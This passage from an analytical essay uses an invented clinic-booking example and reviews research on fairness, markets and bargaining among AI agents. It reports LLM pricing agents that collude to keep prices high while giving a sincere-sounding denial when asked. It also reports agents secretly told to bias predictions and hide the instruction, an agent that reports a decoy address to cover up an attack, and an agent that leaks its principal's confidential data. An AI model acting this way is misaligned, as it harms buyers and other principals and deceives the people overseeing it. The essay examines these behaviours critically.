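A limit in the protocol is simpler. Rule 2 prevents holding several slots, and use rises from 45 appointments to 60. It disadvantages patients who had a good reason to hold two slots because they don't yet know which day they can come. Designers will probably have to write such limits themselves. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews agent protocols and finds that they cover whether an agent can reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but not yet who gets a resource that many agents want.

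Finally, the clinics could use a central allocator, a program that collects every patient's preferences and assigns the slots. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation between language-model agents with several established matching procedures. The procedures generally produced more efficient and more stable results, where greater stability means that fewer pairs preferred each other to the partners they got. The agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do in comparable experiments, which matters because an allocator that receives false preferences will allocate badly. However, one procedure under which lying never benefits an agent did not always produce more honesty than another that lacks this guarantee.

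An allocator also needs good information. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared direct bargaining between two agents with a mediator that proposed a single trade, which both agents had to accept. Across 30 simulated markets, direct bargaining produced more welfare when the information about each side's values was sparse or coarse, because the agents could learn from each other's offers. A good allocator for the clinics might need patients' diagnoses and calendars, which would reduce patients' privacy and give whoever runs the allocator a lot of power.

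All four remedies need a common authority, which an open setting lacks. Restraint by a single agent is no substitute, because in the clinic example an agent that held back alone would cut its user's chance from 54% to 23%.

### How well agent markets serve their users

Welfare can also depend on how agents find their options, not only on their incentives. In Bansal and colleagues' larger simulation, agents for 100 customers could order from 300 businesses. When each agent saw the three best matches, the strongest models came very close to the maximum possible welfare. They did worse with ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut consumer welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

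One reason may be that the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. In such a market, a restaurant gains more by responding faster than by improving its food.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting interests. Newer models than these 2025 ones may make fewer mistakes, but they would not fix the clinic dilemma. Before paying for better agents, it is therefore worth checking whether a network's losses come from mistakes or from its rules. A designer can do this by calculating what agents that made no mistakes would achieve under the same rules. Any remaining shortfall is due to the rules.

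### When cooperation harms everyone else

Pricing agents can have the opposite problem and cooperate too well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. With GPT-4, prices settled above the competitive level, and under one wording of the instructions profits came close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

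The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. Merchants can act in good faith, ask their AI models whether the models would collude, receive a sincere-sounding "no", and still end up with collusive prices.

For the sellers, this is a social dilemma that the agents have solved. In Lee's market, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and pushes each rival's down to 0.08. The firms do best as a group if they all keep the monopoly price, just as the paid-agent patients would do best if every agent held one slot. But restraint by booking agents leaves more slots for patients with free agents, whereas restraint by pricing agents makes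 buyers pay more. A test that measures cooperation by the agents' combined reward would score both groups highly.

Collusion can also resemble a sensible division of labour. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of several products to make and divided the market between them.

Researchers dispute how easily collusion survives outside such tidy experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between agents often weaken it. Two agents told to plan for the long term priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them planned only for the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Three long-term planners priced 36% above the competitive level, but five priced only 3% above it.

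Lee's results make it hard to rely on such differences. Lee tested cheap models from four developers in four-firm markets, alone and in combination, and ran each line-up 20 times. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion, and adding Gemini tended to increase it. Four sellers were enough to weaken collusion in one experiment but not in the other, which suggests that the choice of model matters at least as much as the number of firms.

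How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that received only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing periodically moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

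Passing a test for collusion may be weak evidence of benefit, because a market could pass while serving buyers worse than a cartel would. Lee's GPT markets captured none of the monopoly profit, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), three of five simulated markets became collusive. Replacing one of the two firms' agents with a fresh one usually broke the pattern by pushing prices even higher.

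It is therefore better to measure what buyers pay and how many of them buy. Nobody knows the exact competitive price outside a simulation, but an auditor can compare similar markets before and after firms adopt the software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) that did roughly this. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

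### What courts and regulators have done

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that the software relied on confidential information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the software must stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents, and that RealPage must remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts and may train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old. The settlement includes three years of outside monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025).

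A court approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage admits nothing and the court makes no finding on whether the software broke the law.

A federal court has also approved nearly $360 million in settlements of renters' private claims against RealPage and large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A jury might still decide the District of Columbia's case, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

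The federal settlement mainly targets the sharing of confidential data through a common supplier. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for that approach. But the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment shared no confidential data or pricing service. They reached high prices by watching prices that any competitor could see, so the settlement's limits on confidential data would not have stopped them. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, which is hard to find when the agents never communicate and no person intended the result. In May 2026 a senior Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning indicates what prosecutors expect of companies, but it doesn't settle whether it is illegal for independent agents to learn to keep prices high.

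## How to specify and measure justice

The clinics' second threshold limits the gap between patients with paid agents and patients with free ones to 5 percentage points. This limit covers only part of what people mean by justice. A full specification must separately address how the system distributes benefits, whether it treats groups differently, and whether its procedure is fair.

An allocation can be fair in its outcome but not in its procedure, or the reverse. If a manager privately picked 42 paid-agent patients and 18 free-agent patients, the figures would match those of Rule 2, but no patient could know the criteria or challenge them. A public lottery is a fair procedure, but it may leave the sickest patient without an appointment.

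Researchers have paid most attention to bias against social groups. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, screened 350 papers and kept 18. Half of the 18 aim to reduce such bias, most often by gender. The rest tie fairness to legal and governance norms, or study how agents share influence and responsibility. The studies measure fairness in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. None of them is mainly about who gets how much, perhaps because the review selected papers for their relevance to software engineering. Designers concerned with distribution have to borrow from economics and philosophy.

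### Four measures

As before, uᵢ(x) is how well person i does under option x, and n is the number of people. r_A(x) and r_B(x) are the shares of groups A and B that receive the benefit under x.

Sum: u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

Maximin: choose the option x with the highest value of min(u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x))

Gini index: the total of |uᵢ(x) − uⱼ(x)| over all ordered pairs of people ÷ (2n² × the average of u(x))

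Gap between group rates: |r_A(x) − r_B(x)|

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst-off person or group does best. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. The table applies these measures to the three booking rules. For maximin and the first Gini index, it assigns each patient their group's average chance.

| Invented figures | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
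|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum (appointments used) | 45 | 60 | 62 |
| Chance of the worst-off group | 23% | 60% | 40% |
| Gap between the groups, in points | 31.0 | 0 | 31.4 |
| Gini index of patients' chances | 0.14 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Gini index of appointments used | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Rule 3 is best by the sum, with 62 appointments. Rule 2 is best by maximin, because 60% of each group uses an appointment, compared with 71% and 40% under Rule 3.

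The clinics can also choose a weighting between these two extremes. Rule 2 gives free-agent patients six more appointments than Rule 3 does and paid-agent patients eight fewer, so it scores higher on any weighted sum that counts an appointment for a free-agent patient as worth more than 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33, times one for a paid-agent patient. Someone who finds maximin too extreme might still accept a weight of 1.5.

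The gap alone is a poor guide, because it is slightly smaller under Rule 1 than under Rule 3 even though both groups do much better under Rule 3. The Gini index of chances is lower under Rule 3 because it measures inequality relative to the average, but it also needs a measure of how well people are doing alongside it.

The last row of the table shows that the choice of rule depends on what the clinics compare. At least 38 patients get nothing under each of the three rules, so if the clinics apply maximin to individual outcomes, the worst-off patient always has zero and the rules tie. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, favoured a tie-break that the economist John Harsanyi describes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). If the worst-off do equally well under two options, the clinics would compare the second-worst-off, then the third, and so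 on. When outcomes are either 0 or 1, this means choosing the option that leaves the fewest people with nothing, which is Rule 3. Maximin therefore favours Rule 2 if the clinics apply it to chances, and Rule 3 if they apply it to outcomes with this tie-break.

It seems better to judge a booking rule by patients' chances, since the clinics control the odds but not who gets lucky. But even when chances are equal each week, some patients can lose repeatedly. Under Rule 2, a patient who re-enters the lottery each week has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of losing three times in a row. The clinics should track how long each patient has waited, and could give better odds to people who have already lost.

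### When equal rates are unjust

Equal rates are a sensible target only if the groups have equal need. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in the invented example are urgent, ten with paid agents and ten with free ones. Urgent cases then make up a seventh of the paid-agent group and a third of the free-agent group. On average, Rule 2's lottery gives appointments to six urgent patients in each group and leaves out the other four in each. The gap between the groups' appointment rates is zero, but 13% of free-agent patients are urgent and get no appointment, compared with 6% of paid-agent patients.

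Now suppose the clinics see all 20 urgent patients first and use a lottery to fill the other 40 appointments from the 80 routine patients. Half of the routine patients in each group get one. Overall, 57% of paid-agent patients and 67% of free-agent patients use an appointment. This gap of almost 10 points fails the justice threshold, although it exists only because the free-agent patients are sicker.

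The clinics can repair the threshold by applying it separately to urgent and routine patients, which brings both gaps to zero. Researchers do something similar when they compare true positive rates, the share of people in each group who receive a favourable decision among those who actually qualify for one.

This repair relies on the record of who is urgent. If free-agent patients lose their "urgent" flags more often on the way to the clinic, the patients who lost them will count as routine, and the repaired measure will show no gap. The clinics should sort patients by the flag the doctor sent, even if a different flag or none arrived.

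A fair lottery will also often fail the threshold by chance. When 60 of 100 patients use an appointment, the number of free-agent patients among them varies around 18 with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Each appointment that moves from one group to the other changes the gap by almost 5 points, so the gap stays within the threshold in only about half of all weeks. The clinics need to average the gap over about 18 weeks before a fair lottery will pass 95% of the time, or they could remove this source of variation by holding a separate draw for each group.

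Attendance records don't show how the clinics chose patients, so assessing the procedure requires separate evidence. The clinics could publish the method and the random number behind each draw, then measure how many allocations an outsider can reproduce. They could also record how many of the patients who challenged a result got an answer.

### Unequal agents without discrimination

None of the three booking rules mentions the type of agent. Rule 1 lets anyone hold several slots, but only paid agents can do so. Rule 3 has no lottery, so slots go to whoever asks first, and paid agents may ask faster. An auditor who sent the clinics pairs of requests, identical except for the agent's name, would find no discrimination under either rule, even though the gap would still be 31 points.

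Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings shows the same effect with real goods. In one run, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold a broken folding bicycle for $65. In another, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices, so users could not make up the difference with better instructions. People got the weaker model by chance in this market, but if they had to buy their agents, the disadvantage would probably fall on those with less money.

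Requiring each agent to treat everyone alike would therefore not have helped the owner of the bicycle. The requirement has to apply to the protocol or the outcome. Rule 2 is a protocol that meets it, because speed and extra holds give no advantage in a lottery with one entry per patient. A designer could also give everyone an agent that meets a minimum standard, but this is harder to maintain because the standard has to rise whenever the paid agents improve.

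### Training agents to help the worst-off

Another approach is to build a concern for distribution into the agents. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, did this with a method called RAWL·E. They tested it in a simple simulated world where agents gather berries, eat them to stay alive, and can throw them to one another. At each step, an agent does the following:

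1. It observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent.
2. It moves, eats a berry or throws one, choosing with a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action.
3. An "ethics module" compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the action. It returns a bonus of 0.4 if the lowest level rose, 0 if it stayed the same, and a penalty of 0.4 if it fell.
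4. The agent adds this number to its ordinary reward and updates its network.
5. A "norms module" stores the behaviour as an if–then rule. It scores each rule by how often the agent has used it and how much reward followed, with a discount for age. A rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it.

RAWL·E agents learn to share because throwing a berry to the worst-off agent brings a larger reward than eating it. An ordinary agent in the trial receives 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one, so it gains more in the short run by eating. A RAWL·E agent receives 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.9 for throwing one to the worst-off agent (0.5 plus the 0.4 bonus). One norm that emerged was to throw a berry when the agent's own health is high, it has a medium number of berries and a neighbour is doing badly.

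The same arithmetic shows that the agents don't follow maximin strictly. A strict version would never accept a loss to the worst-off in return for a gain elsewhere. These agents add rewards and penalties together, so the 0.8 for finding a berry outweighs the 0.4 penalty for such a loss. The bonus is also the same for a tiny improvement to the lowest well-being as for a large one.

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes, each with four agents and at most 50 steps. In the main scenario, each agent could gather berries only on its own plot, and some plots grew more than others. The table gives the averages.

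| Main scenario | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The text gives the ordinary agents' total well-being as 20.60, but that is the RAWL·E agents' total for berries. Only the table's value, 51.50, fits the reported effect size.

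Inequality halved, and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by half. Well-being means how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The worst-off clearly had better reserves, but it is less clear that they ate more, because the differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant. In a second scenario, where tall and short agents could reach different berries, the Gini index fell from 0.12 to 0.07 and the lowest well-being rose from 5.81 to 7.69.

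The trial's published settings do not match its results. Agents start with a health of 5.0 and lose 0.01 at each step, so none of them should die within 50 steps. Yet the average episode ended before step 50, which happens only if every agent has died. One of the settings is probably a misprint. The code is public, so anyone repeating the trial can check.

The trial also didn't test a choice like the clinics', where helping the worse-off group means two fewer appointments overall, because total well-being rose along with the minimum. It compared the agents with ones that had no ethics module, not with ones trained to raise total well-being. The results therefore support giving agents some concern for others, but they don't show that maximin is the best way to do so. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that agents combining several ethical principles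 produced fairer and more sustainable results in a similar berry world than agents following a single principle.

The most serious obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that step 1 gives every agent access to everyone's well-being. In the clinic network, each booking agent would need data on how ill all 100 patients were. This would be a severe loss of privacy, and it would give every patient's agent a reason to exaggerate its patient's illness. The clinics already hold much of this information, so it makes more sense for them to apply the principle through the booking rule, but in an open setting nobody has the information.

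### Does Rawls support this?

Woodgate and colleagues chose maximin partly because it has support from moral philosophy. Agents that only copy existing behaviour may copy unjust behaviour, and an independently justified principle could prevent that. But it is doubtful how much Rawls supports using maximin for agents that share berries.

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. He argued that they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. He meant this principle for the basic structure of society, such as its constitution and main economic arrangements, and not for single choices. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also warned against confusing maximin as a standard of equity with maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which he called "two very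 different things". The difference matters in practice for booking agents, because an agent that used the rule for uncertainty on behalf of its own user would guard against the worst case by holding as many slots as it could, and that behaviour makes Rule 1 so bad for free-agent patients.

Harsanyi uses a medical example to show what can go wrong if maximin governs single choices. A doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor must treat the second patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks this is plainly wrong, because the first patient would benefit far more. He adds that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, so even a trivial gain for them would outweigh enormous losses for everyone else.

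Rawls's restriction of maximin to the basic structure of society partly answers Harsanyi's example, since a doctor's choice between two patients is not part of that structure. That answer doesn't apply to RAWL·E, because throwing a berry is a single choice too. Anyone who extends maximin to individual agents' actions has to respond to Harsanyi directly, either by accepting what maximin implies in his example or by giving the worst-off less than absolute priority. The second option seems much more plausible. RAWL·E in effect takes it, though only because of how it adds up rewards.

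The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Rawls's restriction of his principle to the basic structure is unstable. Rawls focused on the basic structure because it deeply affects people's lives, and he sometimes included the family, although the law dictates little of what families do. Cohen replied that if deep effects are the reason, personal choices and a society's habits belong in the basic structure too. He was thinking of talented people who endorse Rawls's principle in politics but insist on higher pay before they will use their talents. Some of Rawls's defenders, who read him as closer to Kant, respond that the principle concerns only institutions that coerce people.

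Cohen's argument suits RAWL·E better than Rawls's own view does, because the method changes the habits of a whole population of agents. A norm that 90% of agents follow can affect the worst-off as much as a written rule. But Cohen was criticising people for ignoring a principle they claimed to accept. A patient who hires a booking agent may never have accepted maximin, and might reasonably object if the agent gave away a slot to follow it. Coordination would also be a problem if agents followed different fairness rules.

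For the clinics, the principle fits the booking rule better than the agents. The rule resembles a small institution because it binds everyone and patients can't easily avoid it. This is only an analogy, and Rawls might well have thought different principles apply to a clinic. Still, it suggests judging the booking rule partly by how its worst-off group fares, and deciding between two particular patients by need and likely benefit.

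### Bias in groups of agents

So far the inequality has come from the rules or from differences between agents, but it might also arise when agents discuss a decision. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 systems, each built from three different language models. Twelve systems predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The models discussed each case until all three agreed or they had completed five rounds. In one format they responded to each other's answers from the start, and in the other each wrote an independent draft first. Madigan and colleagues measured how much the systems' accuracy differed between men and women.

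The table shows three of the income systems.

| Models in the system | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion, in the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first system was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of them. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from the bias of its members.

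These examples are too small to carry that conclusion. The income test used 488 cases. If a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, and the models were right about 80% of the time, the standard error of a gap is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/325 + 1/163)) ≈ 0.04

The first system's gap exceeded those of its members by 0.018 to 0.028, which is well within this error. The error in the comparison is somewhat smaller than the formula gives, because every system answered the same 488 questions and some of the error cancels out. But even if a system and one of its members differed in correctness on only 5% of cases, the standard error of the change would still be about 0.02, roughly as large as the change itself. Among 20 systems and two formats, a few results like this would probably turn up by chance, so a test before release would need many more cases.

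Across all 20 systems, the accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data, relative to the gap of a member model. The gap in true positive rates fell by a median of 80% on both datasets, while the gap in precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are correct, rose by 6% on the income data and 10% on the credit data. A few increases were very large, and in the most extreme 1% of comparisons the accuracy gap more than doubled.

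Some of the largest increases look large partly because they are calculated relative to a very small gap, and they may not mean that discussion created new bias. In the third system, discussion in the first format produced a precision gap of 0.256, eleven times the 0.023 gap of one member, Grok 4. But the other two members had gaps of 0.153 and 0.277, so the group was no more biased than its most biased member.

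An accuracy gap is also weak evidence of unfair treatment. In the full income dataset, about 11% of the women and 31% of the men earn over $50,000. A program that answered "no" for everyone would be right for 89% of the women and 69% of the men. This gap of 0.20 would exceed every accuracy gap in the table, although the program treats all applicants identically.

Madigan and colleagues are right that auditors should test the whole system, because discussion may change a model's bias. But their experiment provides only modest evidence that discussion itself creates new bias.

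*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) tests how a group of agents responds to a planted bias. The researchers had language models predict which school students would fail a course, and secretly told some agents to favour one sex in borderline cases and to hide the instruction. They then added the fall in the favoured sex's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other sex's. A result of 0 means that the instruction had no effect.

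In the full version of the system, one agent summarised patterns in the data, then a second agent and a conventional statistical model each made predictions. The system used the statistical model's answer if the two predictions agreed, and a third agent acted as judge if they didn't. The table shows the effect of favouring girls in mathematics.

| Model used for all three agents | Effects of biasing each agent alone, added up | Effect of biasing all three together |
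|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of agents amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts. This is clearly true of Gemini 3 here. The difference for GPT-5.4 was within the margin of error, and for the other three models the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The mathematics dataset has only 395 students, and the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing. On a larger dataset of students taking Portuguese, Gemini's joint effect was 0.140, compared with a sum of 0.113, but this difference was also within the margin of error. It seems that amplification depends heavily on the model and the data, and that groups sometimes dampen a bias instead.

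The statistical model helped more reliably. When only the predicting agent was instructed to favour girls in mathematics, adding the statistical model and the judge cut the average effect by 74%. The protection was weaker when all the agents had this instruction, because disagreements became more common and went to a judge that was also biased. A conventional program is therefore most useful where no agent can overrule it. In the clinic network, for example, an ordinary random number generator could run the lottery, and no language model could change the result.

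## How to coordinate agents that apply the principles differently

A tamper-proof lottery helps only if the clinics have agreed to hold one. Suppose each clinic in the invented example has its own agent, and the clinics leave the choice of booking rule to these agents. One clinic's agent maximises the total number of appointments used, so it proposes Rule 3. Another clinic's agent follows maximin and proposes Rule 2. The third clinic's agent accepts whatever the other two agree on. If those two don't agree, the network falls back on Rule 1.

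| Appointments used, and chance of the worst-off group (invented figures) | Maximin agent proposes Rule 3 | Maximin agent proposes Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total-maximising agent proposes Rule 3 | 62 used, 40% | 45 used, 23% |
| Total-maximising agent proposes Rule 2 | 45 used, 23% | 60 used, 60% |

Both agents could accept the same principle, for example that every patient's interests count equally. One applies it by giving each appointment the same value, and the other by making sure neither group falls far behind. By its own standard, each agent does better under the other's rule than under Rule 1.

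The agents can still end up with Rule 1. If each assigns a 50% probability to the other giving way, both do better on average by holding out. For the total-maximising agent, the expected number of appointments is 53.5 if it insists on Rule 3 and 52.5 if it proposes Rule 2. For the maximin agent, the worst-off group's expected chance is 41.5% if it insists on Rule 2 and 31.5% if it gives way. So both insist, and patients use 45 appointments, at least 15 fewer than under Rule 2 or Rule 3, which differ by only two appointments.

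### Disagreement over what is fair

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. The agents disagree about which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that would benefit them all. In one of their examples, two players get nothing unless they make the same choice. One shared choice pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 and 2. Maximising the sum favours 4 and 1, while maximising the lower payoff (maximin) favours 2 and 2. A third reasonable standard, maximising the product of the players' average payoffs, favours tossing a coin between the two.

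A coin toss between Rules 2 and 3 would fill 61 appointments on average and give free-agent patients a 50% chance. Both agents should prefer that to Rule 1. But the gap between the groups would average about 16 points, which fails the clinics' justice threshold.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents separately, then matched agents from different pairs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In games where agents could cooperate on different terms, they did slightly worse than training partners if both pursued the same welfare function, and much worse if they pursued different ones. The scoring was generous, since a pair got full marks if its result was the best by any of the welfare functions in use. In one game, some agents also punished a partner for following a different standard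 of fairness, as if it had cheated.

The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. An agent that detected a partner following a different standard first picked again at random from its own set, and punished the partner only if the mismatch persisted. In the simpler bargaining game, cooperation then failed only when the two agents' sets did not overlap. However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both the sum of payoffs and a standard that penalises inequality will follow whichever one its partner insists on.

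This gives each clinic an incentive to send a rigid agent, because rigid agents get their preferred rule more often, even though two rigid agents produce Rule 1. A flexible total-maximising agent would accept Rule 2 and lose only two appointments. The clinics should therefore agree on a welfare function, or at least on how to break a deadlock, before their agents interact. Agreement is probably harder in practice than in these experiments, because the learning agents had full information about each other's rewards, which different companies' agents usually won't have.

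Language-model agents can talk through their differences, but they often miss a better deal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, ran contract negotiations between buyers' and sellers' agents. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, another contract could have helped one side without hurting the other.

### An experiment with negotiating agents

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue that fairness can emerge from negotiation even if neither agent is fair by itself. They had two language-model agents propose how to divide a hospital's scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds, ventilators and nursing hours, among eight patients. Only one agent received an ethical theory, through passages from a text such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other had either no theory or instructions to favour patients who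 were white, young, male or rich. The agents exchanged proposals and criticisms for three rounds. The researchers ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six theories and two kinds of opponent.

Each patient's score is the share of their needs that an allocation meets. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one unit of a drug counts as much as a full course. Each theory combines these scores differently. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest score, and the utilitarian measure is the sum of the scores weighted by each patient's chance of survival.

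In the final proposals from the agent with Rawls's theory, the lowest patient score averaged 0.67, compared with 0.37 for an opponent without a theory. When the agent faced the biased opponent, its average was 0.59 and the opponent's was 0.06.

The two agents clearly proposed different allocations, but this doesn't show that negotiation made anything fairer. The results table gives separate scores for each agent's final proposal, with no score for a joint allocation and no comparison with the opening proposals. The biased agent's final proposals were still very bad for the worst-off patient. The other agent did worse by its own standard against the biased agent than against the neutral one, so the bias may have influenced it.

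Chaki and colleagues describe only one debate round by round, and they call it a negative example. Negotiation made the plans worse. The hospital had 45 units of one drug, but the agents' final plans allocated 50 and 53. The lowest patient score fell from 0.50 in the first agent's opening plan to 0.25.

The agent given a theory was also not always the one that served it best. Against the neutral opponent, agents with three other theories beat the Rawlsian agent on the Rawlsian measure. The agent told to give priority to the disadvantaged scored highest of the three, at 0.74. A clinic that wants maximin should test what its agent proposes.

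### Does Arrow's theorem explain the failures?

Chaki and colleagues say that the agents' failure to converge on a fair outcome is a structural consequence of Arrow's theorem, not a flaw in the debate. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1951. It concerns rules that combine the rankings of a finite group of two or more individuals, over at least three options, into one group ranking. All the rankings must be complete (they compare every pair of options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

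- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the individuals rank A and B.
- There is no dictator, meaning no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Chaki and colleagues leave out the condition that the voting method must work for every possible combination of rankings. This matters here because a method that fails for some combinations may still work for the one at hand. The total-maximising agent ranks the booking rules 3, 2, 1, and the maximin agent ranks them 2, 3, 1. Suppose the third clinic's agent ranks them by the gap between the groups, which gives 2, 1, 3. In a majority vote, Rule 2 beats both of the others and Rule 3 beats Rule 1, so the group has a clear ranking of 2, 3, 1, which is consistent with the theorem.

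The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. The sum and maximin also compare how well off different people are. Chaki and colleagues' own measures do this too, so the theorem doesn't rule out a hospital allocating resources by any one of them.

Arrow's conditions don't require fairness to patients either. They concern how the group's ranking responds to those who do the ranking, in this case the agents. A hospital that always followed one fair agent would have a dictator in Arrow's sense, yet it might treat its patients very well. The theorem also can't explain why two agents would hand out more of a drug than the hospital has.

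It does become relevant if the clinics want a standing rule for combining their agents' rankings but cannot compare how strongly the agents favour each option. They must then give up one of the conditions. For example, suppose each of the two disagreeing agents gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, and Rules 2 and 3 tie with three points each. Someone then proposes Rule 4, a slightly worse copy of Rule 3, and the agents give 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Rule 3 now gets five points and Rule 2 gets four. Adding Rule 4 has broken the tie, although neither agent has changed its ranking of Rules 2 and 3. Clinics that use points should therefore control who can add options to the vote.

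### When the principles conflict

Agents that share a welfare function can still face conflicts between the principles. Explicability favours openness, because auditors need to see prices and messages. But openness can hurt buyers. The pricing agents that Bichler and colleagues studied could sustain high prices when they saw their rivals' full price history.

Openness can hurt an agent's own principal too. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, a supplier's agent and a customer's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. Secrecy can be just as bad. In a security test, an agent with private instructions to cover up an attack saw proof of the attack's origin and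 still reported a decoy address.

Designers can remove much of this conflict by specifying who may learn what, and when. An auditor could see every price immediately, while competitors could see only old or aggregated figures. The RealPage settlement uses a similar delay for confidential data.

Where a conflict remains, there are four common ways to resolve it.

| Method | Choice of rule (invented figures) | What an auditor needs |
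|---|---|---|
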